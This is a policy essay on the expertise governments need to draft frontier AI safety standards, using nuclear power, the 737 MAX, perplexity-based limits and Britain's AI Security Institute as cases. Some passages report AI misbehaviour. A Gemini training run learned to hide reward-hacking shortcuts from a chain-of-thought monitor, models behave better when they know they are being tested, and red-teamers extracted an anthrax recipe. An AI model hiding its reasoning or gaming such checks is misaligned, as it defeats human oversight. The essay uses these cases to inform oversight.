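Governments that learn second-hand depend on what the owners choose to share, and AI has become less open, whereas nuclear power became more so. In 2020 roughly as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, and only four came with fully open code, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing the size of some of their largest models, the amount of training data and the length of training. They have commercial and security reasons for this, since publishing such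 details helps anyone who wants to copy the models. No equivalent of the Geneva conference is in prospect at which they would share them.

### When the manufacturer knows more: the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators, too, have always known less than the manufacturers. To work around this, the FAA has long appointed designees, people outside the agency who inspect and approve work on its behalf, many of them employed by the manufacturer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that designees did more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work. In 2009 the agency began letting whole company departments take on the role and choose their own designees. The sociologist John Downer has argued that regulators cope with knowing less by judging the people who build an aircraft more than the aircraft itself.

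This worked for decades, and airline travel became very safe. Then two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only the faulty one, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

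The FAA had known of MCAS in its original, milder form, which could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds as well. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other, so nobody at the agency could see what the whole system now did. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decides on pilot training. The manuals and training for the MAX left out MCAS on that group's advice.

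Staffing was part of the problem. About 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing at the start of the project and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. But a House of Representatives committee also found cases in which FAA specialists had understood a hazard and their own managers had sided with Boeing. In one case, hiring more specialists would not have helped, because the FAA's specialists already wanted Boeing to protect the rudder cables better against flying debris from a broken engine.

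The damage spread because other countries had relied on the FAA. Most aviation authorities reviewed the MAX only in a limited way before accepting the American certificate, which is how the system normally works and is usually a sensible division of labour. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. European and Canadian regulators then insisted on examining the changes themselves before letting it fly again, which they could do only because they had kept enough engineers. A country that had left all of this work to the FAA had to wait and then decide which regulator to trust.

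Congress passed a reform law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf and forbids managers to interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system. Congress also authorised extra money for engineers and other technical staff.

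Congress kept delegation, however. Lawmakers evidently thought the FAA would never know the aircraft as well as Boeing does, so they tried to make sure that it knew enough to check Boeing's work and that Boeing had to report changes. This seems the right aim for AI too. A developer can give a model more training or new tools after an outside body has tested it, much as Boeing changed MCAS after the first assessment, and the test results then apply only to the earlier version. Writing a standard that makes developers report such changes would take some expertise, but enforcing it would take much less.

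The aviation comparison is also weaker because AI developers cannot predict their products' behavior as well as aircraft manufacturers can. Boeing's engineers can calculate how a wing will behave before anyone builds it, which gives the manufacturer a very large head start. With AI, as Belfield observes, people often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. Developers therefore have to test a finished model much as an outsider would, though with more chips and more time, and a government team with good access can find things that they missed. Developers keep their full advantage on what happens before the model is finished, such as the training data, the abandoned versions and the security around the model's parameters.

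Governments could still try the approach they took with nuclear technology. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training runs. He argues for it mainly on grounds of legitimacy and security, but it would also let governments see how frontier models are made, much as the AEC learned from the reactors it owned. The partnership would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars if training costs rose as he expected. It would also recreate the AEC's conflict of interest, because the same governments would be building the models and deciding whether they were safe.

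## What would a frontier AI safety standards committee need to know?

An FAA engineer didn't need to be able to design a 737 to question MCAS, but did need to know what a limit of 2.5 degrees would do to an aircraft in flight. An AI committee likewise needs to understand what each number or clause in a draft standard would do. Some of that knowledge is in published papers, some comes only from doing the work, and some is held only by the developers.

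### How developers train models

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Through RL, the model learns to write software, solve science problems and behave like an assistant.

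A committee needs to understand both stages before it can decide which models its rules cover. California's and New York's AI safety laws decide this by compute, the amount of calculation that training uses, and treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than that, often far less. Outsiders had tended to guess too high, according to a detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The threshold looked sensible when legislators set it, but the people who knew it had stopped working were Anthropic employees. Anthropic has wanted a threshold ten times lower since June.

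Plenty of knowledge about training AI models is public. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists at least ten techniques that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, have described in print. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips, which a civil servant with a modest budget could enter for practice. Chinese developers later used one method from the contest, an optimiser called Muon, in large models.

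The knowledge that developers keep secret may be the more important part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public text, from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given result about 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Their runs were ten million times smaller than the legal threshold, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. If it does, an outsider who has read every paper on methods still knows little about the larger source of progress, because developers say little about their data. Outside estimates of the overall pace of progress are also uncertain. Changing some of the statistical assumptions could move them by nearly a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

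### Testing, and the errors in tests

A committee needs to know enough about evaluation to decide what a developer must measure, how hard testers must try, and what result should trigger action. Many test questions are public, but people learn elicitation, the skill of drawing out what a model can do, through practice. Developers also keep some of the best methods to themselves. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, its documentation mentioned internal techniques for getting answers that the model would normally refuse to give. The online commentary *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that Britain's institute had tested the model without these techniques, and warned that users with more time might later find what the testers had missed.

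Many safety commitments say that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will take a certain precaution. A weak test for that capability undermines the commitment. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, wrote in a call for research proposals that evaluations were not on track to be strong enough to support such commitments.

Statistics is the most public of these subjects and perhaps the easiest to neglect. MMLU was for years a standard exam for language models, but about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, so an honest score can't get much above 93 per cent, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. A standard that required action once a model scored 95 per cent would never take effect.

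Overlapping scores cause a subtler problem. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and gives an uncertainty range for most models. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1 (range 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2 (range 153.7 to 159.7). A limit of 156 would allow GPT-5.2 Pro and block GPT-5.3 Codex, although the data can't show that they differ. The committee would have to say whether the limit applies to the score itself or to the top of the range, and a cautious drafter would pick the top. Any government with a statistics office employs people who could explain this problem.

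### Biology, chemistry and cyber security

Specialists in these fields help a committee decide which abilities are dangerous enough to need a rule. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, describes one common method in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without.

Suppose that in a hypothetical trial simulating steps of a biological attack, 5 of 50 novices succeed alone and 10 of 50 succeed with an AI model's help. The success rate doubles, but the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about minus 4 to plus 24 percentage points. The committee needs a statistician to see this, and a biologist to judge whether the simulated steps are the ones that stop real attackers.

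Governments have the most expertise in weapons, because they have run weapons programmes, or defences against them, for generations. American law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a developer needs the government's help even to write the questions that test a model for it. Cyber security expertise is more evenly spread, because private security firms and developers also employ very good hackers, and much of the craft is public.

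Secrecy is a particular problem for an international body. A delegate with a British security clearance can't explain to a Brazilian colleague exactly why a test question is dangerous. The committee could let a cleared national authority write the secret part of a test and report only the result. The other members would then rely on that authority much as most of the world relied on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX.

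### Safeguards, theft and the argument for safety

Once a model can do something dangerous, a committee has to decide what protection is good enough. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run filters over questions and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious use. Researchers have published many ways round these defences. Only the developer sees the traffic that would show how often the defences fail in ordinary use, so a standard would probably have to require developers to report it.

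Model weights (the model's parameters) need to be secure because a thief who copies them gets the model without its filters. Banks, armies and intelligence agencies have long known in general how to protect valuable files, and the agencies also know how foreign governments steal them. The details of a particular developer's network are rightly private. An inspector needs to see them, but a drafting committee mostly doesn't.

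Someone must judge whether the evidence shows that a system is safe enough. Engineers often do this through a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, and nuclear regulators have long experience with them. So governments already employ people who can spot a gap in such an argument, even if those people have never worked on AI. They would need AI specialists to tell them whether the evidence shows what the developer thinks it does. For instance, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with reactors.

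Not all of these subjects are ready for standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) draws on a plan by NIST, the US standards agency, that sorted topics by readiness. NIST thought shared testing practices and plans for responding to incidents were ready, but that techniques for explaining a model's inner workings needed more basic science first. A first committee could write a decent rule on reporting incidents with mostly public knowledge. A rule that limits how capable models may become, which OpenAI has now proposed, would need nearly every kind of knowledge.

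### A live case: limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has *N* tokens, then

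$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Lower is better for both. Pretraining works by pushing the loss down, and log-perplexity is another name for it.

Suppose a text reads "The inspector closed the" and continues "valve and went home". A model gives "valve" a probability of 0.1, "and" 0.5, "went" 0.25 and "home" 0.8. These multiply to 0.01, which makes the loss 1.15 and the perplexity 3.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was about that of a choice among three equally likely words. A better model gives "valve" 0.2 and "went" 0.5, with the other probabilities unchanged. Its loss is 0.80 and its perplexity 2.2.

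*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose only from 37 to 47 per cent across the three models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 per cent, but he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

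He proposes that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until people can understand and monitor AI well enough, according to the passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

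Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's losses and praised OpenAI for going first. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His plainest objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

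| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) identifies the same gap between GPT-4o and o3.

Outsiders can partly check how much this matters. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would be worthwhile, but it would only slow progress by about half. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to put everything into RL. The study also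 left out one large DeepSeek model because it didn't fit on the machine.

Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure. A developer could change how it winds down training, or make the test text differ in format from the training text, so that the loss looked worse while the finished product stayed as good. The developer would lose almost nothing, since customers don't buy a model for its low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. They support the proposal anyway and think competent auditors would catch crude tricks. But the auditors would have to read the training code and datasets, which requires the skills to create them.

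Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier RL, which he considers riskier. His scores for misaligned behaviour in four recent Claude models improve steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). He calls this preliminary, and the largest model was also the most aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they know they are being tested. Four models from one company are weak evidence for an industry-wide rule, but hardly anyone outside the developers could produce more.

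A delegate should also notice which developers each measure favors. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. The phrase in the example above had a probability of 0.01. Split into six tokens instead of four, it gives a loss of 0.77 per token instead of 1.15, though the model predicts the phrase no better. An unadjusted cap would therefore bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff quickly replied that the adjustment is easy, and they are right, since one can measure loss per letter, but someone has to know to ask for it.

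Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add broad capability scores, among other measures. But according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the capability index rests mostly on the company's internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't compare it directly with Epoch AI's public scores. Kaplan would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. In July METR (2026) found that the available figures, such as a fourfold gain in one place and a twofold gain in another, were companies' or researchers' own estimates, and that the people who made them urged great caution. Both companies' proposals depend on numbers that companies supply.

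### What an outside analysis could and could not settle

METR's staff began analyzing OpenAI's data within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had published, leaving out the company's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. ECI scores showed no comparable jump, according to 机器之心.

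Anyone with a spreadsheet could have drawn those lines. Explaining them is harder, and several explanations are in play:

- AI may be speeding up research on pretraining.
- OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used two years of accumulated research at once.
- The change may come partly from the measurement. The blog post Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports this worry from the philosopher Toby Ord, though its author doubts it. OpenAI admits that the test text is small, and it comes from the company's own code.
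- Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain why loss jumped and the capability scores did not. METR offered this as a hypothesis on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Ivanov's study slightly weakens the worry about measurement, since models' scores on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together. The shape of the trend line also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four other measures, and the best fit was a separate line for models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI could probably settle most of the argument quickly because it knows the size, date and data of each of its training runs, while METR can only identify which further figures would help.

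A committee asked to adopt the limit would need answers to at least these questions:

| What the committee must know | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| What perplexity measures | Anyone with a textbook |
| How to compare companies that split text differently | Competent outsiders, once they have each company's figures |
| Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster | OpenAI |
| How much RL adds at a fixed loss | Outsiders for downloadable models, developers for their own |
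| How a developer could inflate its loss unnoticed | People who have trained large models |
| Whether heavier RL makes models behave worse | Mostly the developers |
| Which abilities will appear at the next level of loss | Nobody |
| What progress in monitoring would justify lifting the limit | Researchers inside and outside the developers, who disagree |

Government nominees could handle the first two rows and much of the fourth without help, and an experienced hire could handle the fifth. The nominees would depend on disclosure for the rest, so the committee might do better to write the disclosure rule before setting the limit.

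### A training run that no outsider would have seen

The last row of the table concerns monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other programs to check that reasoning for signs of cheating or deceit. Pachocki suggests that a successor to this method could be the milestone for lifting the first limit, so a committee would have to know when such monitoring fails.

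Google described such a failure on 13 October 2026, in a report titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage this was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google found that the shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent. But the model had also learned to keep quiet about shortcuts, and the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

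An outside tester who received only the finished model would have found far fewer admitted shortcuts in its reasoning, which looks like progress. To see the problem, the tester would need a record of what the model did as well as what it wrote, and a comparison with a run without the penalty. Outsiders have neither, and without Google's report would have had little reason to ask for them.

A committee that had never heard of such a case might write, "The developer shall reduce the rate of shortcuts found in the model's reasoning." Google's run, with its 61 per cent fall, would have met that rule, yet Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A drafter who knew the cause of the fall would instead require the developer to disclose whether any reward or penalty was applied to the reasoning text. Writing that rule requires no secret information,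 but the drafter must have seen this go wrong or work with someone who has.

### How many people this would take: an illustration

The following sum is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that:

- there are five committees, as at the IAEA, covering training, testing, dangerous abilities, safeguards, and security;
- each committee has 30 members, more than the 19 on ICAO's commission and fewer than the 64 on the IAEA transport committee's list;
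- each member can consult five specialists at home, who between them cover training, evaluation, statistics, security and one of the sciences;
- nobody works for two committees;
- members give a quarter of their time and their supporters one day a week.

Five committees of 30 members each have 150 members. Five supporters for each member add another 750 people, for a total of 900. Their work is equivalent to about 190 full-time jobs, because most of them spend most of their week on something else. A state that filled one seat on every committee would need 30 people, five of whom would travel.

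The total depends mainly on the number of supporters. With ten for each member, it is 1,650 people. If a state's five members shared one team of ten, each state would need 15 people and the world 450. Sharing is plausible because the same statistician can read drafts for several committees, though it gets harder if all five committees send out drafts in the same month.

Few of the 900 need to have trained a frontier model. Many governments already employ statisticians, biologists, security specialists and safety-case engineers, who would need some months of retraining. People with practical experience of training models and eliciting their capabilities are scarce, and the committee would need perhaps two among the five people supporting each member, or 300 worldwide. Thirty states would have to find ten each. In 2024, nine new AI PhDs from the United States and Canada combined went into government.

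## How much frontier AI expertise does the British government hold?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than a hundred technical staff, all recruited since 2023. It is probably the best evidence that a state can build frontier AI expertise quickly without first owning the technology the way the US Atomic Energy Commission did.

### An institute inside a ministry

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who still chairs the institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, DSIT's founding document for AISI, sets out its tasks of testing advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing what it learns. Ministers did not intend it to be a regulator.

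When AISI changed its name in February 2025, a minister told Parliament that its team had always concentrated on AI risks to security, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Other parts of the department dealt with bias and discrimination. So Britain could send a standards committee someone who knows how a model might help a novice make a pathogen, but it would have to look outside AISI for an expert on unfair hiring software.

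AISI is a directorate within a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could shrink or redirect it without asking Parliament. Being inside government also lets its directors brief the prime minister within days. By September 2026 the AI minister held posts in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent department.

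The institute's leadership changed a good deal in 2026. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, Henry de Zoete was director by September, and by late November de Zoete shared the title with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer who had helped build the technical teams, left her full-time post for personal reasons at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June, but in November the AI Security Institute's careers page listed him as the former chief scientist.

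These changes in leadership don't show that AISI has become weaker, because most of the testing depends on more junior staff. They matter more for committee work, where terms can last years. Members of the IAEA's commission serve four years and ICAO's commissioners serve three. If a committee had appointed AISI's director, chief technology officer and chief scientist in the spring, all three would have changed jobs by the end of the autumn.

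### Staff, money and pay

Published staff counts for the AI Security Institute seem to conflict. A New York Times report that The Star carried in May 2026 put the institute's total staff at roughly 100. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. In its annual report for the year to March, DSIT (2026) also put the technical staff at over 100.

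The newspaper's figure most likely describes only the technical staff, in which case the whole institute is larger. Neither count gives a total. "Over 100" could mean 101 or 180, and AISI was still using the phrase in October, so it doesn't show whether the institute has grown since the spring.

The budget figures are harder to compare because they cover different periods:

| Sum | What it pays for | Period |
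|---|---|---|
| £66 million | AISI | 2025–26 |
| £240 million | AISI, at £60 million a year | 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| £360 million | Government backing for AISI, as reported in May 2026 | Not stated |
| £120 million | Extra investment in AISI, announced in October 2026 | Not stated |

The first two rows come from DSIT's research spending plans, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* also reports the £240 million. The £360 million comes from The Star, which printed it five months before the government announced the extra £120 million, so it can't be the sum of £240 million and £120 million. It may combine the four-year settlement with earlier spending, but that is a guess.

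The extra £120 million would greatly increase AISI's budget if it arrives soon. Before October, AISI faced a cut in cash terms from £66 million to £60 million a year, followed by three years without an increase. If the government spread the new money over the last three years of the settlement, AISI would have £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the same package includes a separate £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab.

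Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. This is far above normal civil service pay because the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. Its pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of the base alone. Many of the staff turned down company packages worth millions of dollars. Someone who gave up $2 million a year for the maximum AISI salary, about $195,000, would take a 90 per cent pay cut.

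Salaries take up little of the budget. A hundred technical staff earning the maximum would cost £14.5 million before pensions, or about a quarter of £60 million. The rest has to cover other staff, research grants and computing, but the government could afford more technical people at current pay. The pay limit restricts which people AISI can hire more than how many, because a few of the scarcest specialists might cost as much as a whole team. Hiring under the limit has worked so far because enough good people wanted to spend some time in public service. It would become easier if AI hiring slowed, and harder if company pay kept rising for a few more years.

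### What the staff can do

AISI does more testing than anything else. By the time of DSIT's report, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, or about one a month since its founding. Its red team attacks models to find their weaknesses, using both conversation and thousands of automated prompts. On the day the New York Times visited, a chatbot at first refused to explain how to make anthrax, but four testers got it to give a full recipe. The red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking advice that it was supposed to withhold.

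A committee needs skill in elicitation when it decides how hard a developer must try to break its own model. An AISI tester can tell the committee from experience that an hour of failed attempts proves very little.

#### A simulated attack on a company

AISI built an imitation company network to test how well AI agents can hack. An agent has to complete 32 steps in order, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a skilled person would need about 20 hours. The exercise shows more than a quiz would, because each step depends on earlier ones and the agent has to recover from its own mistakes.

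In a study published in March 2026, AISI's researchers compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving each the same budget of 10 million tokens. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59 per cent. By May, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster than a person.

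The network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results apply more to poorly protected companies than to banks. The effect of the budget is the more useful finding for a standard. If a draft required extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 12 steps on average, a model might pass by scoring 9 on the small budget, then fail by scoring 14 on the large one. It takes someone who has run the test to see that the clause must also specify the budget.

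AISI has also run hacking tests for long enough to show a trend. Models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Freely downloadable models now trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

#### Chatbots and political opinions

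The persuasion study, published in *Science* in December 2025, required quite different skills. AISI researchers and university colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, and the researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had not had such a conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

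Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. A 51 per cent gain would turn a shift of 8 points on an opinion scale into one of about 12. Using a bigger model or tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

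A committee might have guessed, as many people would, that the danger lay in large models that know a lot about each voter, and so written rules about personal data and left out training for persuasion. The evidence is limited because participants had agreed to a political conversation that most voters would probably close. Still, the project shows that AISI has access to experimental psychologists, statisticians, and people who can train a model for a purpose as well as question it. The ability to train models was among the scarcest skills in the list of what a committee needs, though training an existing model further is much easier than building a frontier model from nothing.

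#### Where the expertise runs out

The AI Security Institute's published research areas can be set beside the five imaginary committees used earlier to estimate staffing:

| Committee | What the British government has |
|---|---|
| Training | Experience of further training for AISI's own studies, but no frontier training run |
| Testing | AISI's main work, including Inspect, its free software for running evaluations |
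| Dangerous abilities | AISI teams on hacking, autonomous AI and influence over people, with defence scientists to consult on weapons |
| Safeguards | AISI teams on safeguards, on making models behave as intended, and on controlling models that don't |
| Security | Not on AISI's list, but the National Cyber Security Centre has long experience of protecting secrets |

Britain could find a credible nominee for four of the five. The gap is in training, because developers don't tell AISI's researchers how they make their best models.

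Knowledge is also spreading slowly to other officials. Training that an AISI staff member helped develop has reached over 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Such training could help officials apply a standard, but it won't qualify anyone to draft one.

### The letter of 29 November

At the end of November, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister about AI's role in AI development, a subject on which the developers also have opinions. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published the next day, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result. They could not say how far this would go, or whether AI would eventually build better AI with no people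 involved.

They were blunter about current safety methods. The Straits Times quotes them as writing that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows the techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They said they were highly uncertain about the larger danger that AI could outrun human oversight, but they didn't hedge their claim about the evidence in the same way.

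A rule that made developers show, for each substantially stronger model, that their safety methods still work would be better than one that required every developer to use the best current methods. The second rule would be the easiest to agree on, but if the directors are right, a developer could follow it perfectly with a much more capable model and still be unsafe.

The letter also shows why it is useful for a government to have its own experts. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and told MPs that people in the industry were worried too. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister reads two passages of the letter aloud and calls AISI "a global asset". He could weigh the companies' warnings against a written opinion from people the government employs, much as the invented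 nuclear delegate checked the operator's estimate with her own engineers. Outsiders can't judge that opinion as easily, because a four-page letter can't set out the testing behind it.

### Doubts about the institute

AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reasons, since a full account of how testers got the anthrax recipe would help other people get one. But a standards committee has to persuade other states, and a British delegate who says "our tests show this threshold is too high" needs evidence to show them. Published work, like the network study, is much more useful for that purpose than better work that AISI can't discuss.

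On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to de Zoete to complain about AISI. According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, MPs asked in July to meet AISI for an inquiry, but nobody confirmed the request for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when Parliament was in recess. Byrne wrote that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way.

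Britain changed prime minister in July and departments were being reorganised, which may partly explain why AISI struggled to find a date to appear before Parliament. It did give evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The incident is small, but committee work consists largely of meetings, papers and deadlines set by other people, so AISI might also find it hard to serve on five international committees.

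In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise. They also listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to see models or stop their release, and noted that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Nuclear inspectors learn how companies behave under binding rules by enforcing them, and AISI's testers may know little about this because they have not yet had the power to overrule a company.

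The political magazine The House raised a related question in October, in a PoliticsHome article headlined with doubts about whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. Developers cooperate with AISI voluntarily, and they might become more guarded with testers who were about to write rules for them. Standards work would move AISI closer to that rule-writing role, even if another body enforced the rules.

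### Standards work so far

AISI has done much more to improve testing than to write standards. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's support for international standards. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that AISI coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the network of institutes is now called, and has cooperation agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and others. She named no standards body or draft standard. Her answer was short and may omit some work, but she would presumably have mentioned a good example if she had one.

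Britain has one clear success in a formal standards body. The government worked within the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies as well as governments, on the standard EN 304 223, according to a June ministerial answer (UK Parliament, 2026). The standard sets basic security requirements for AI systems, such as protecting them from tampering, and grew out of a voluntary code that DSIT had published. The minister credits the government and doesn't mention AISI. This suggests that Britain has officials who know how to get a text through a standards body, and that they may not be the people who know how to test a frontier model.

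AISI's greatest influence on common practice may have come through its testing software, Inspect. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. When testers in different countries run the same software, their results are easier to compare, even without formal coordination. Inspect helps people run tests, but it doesn't determine what score should stop a release.

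AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. This will be its first prominent attempt at drafting standards.

### How many people could AISI spare?

Attending the meetings would take relatively little staff time. In the earlier illustration, a state with a seat on all five committees needs 30 part-time people, equivalent to a little over six full-time staff. That is about 6 per cent of AISI's technical staff if AISI did all the work, though statisticians and security specialists elsewhere in government could do some of it.

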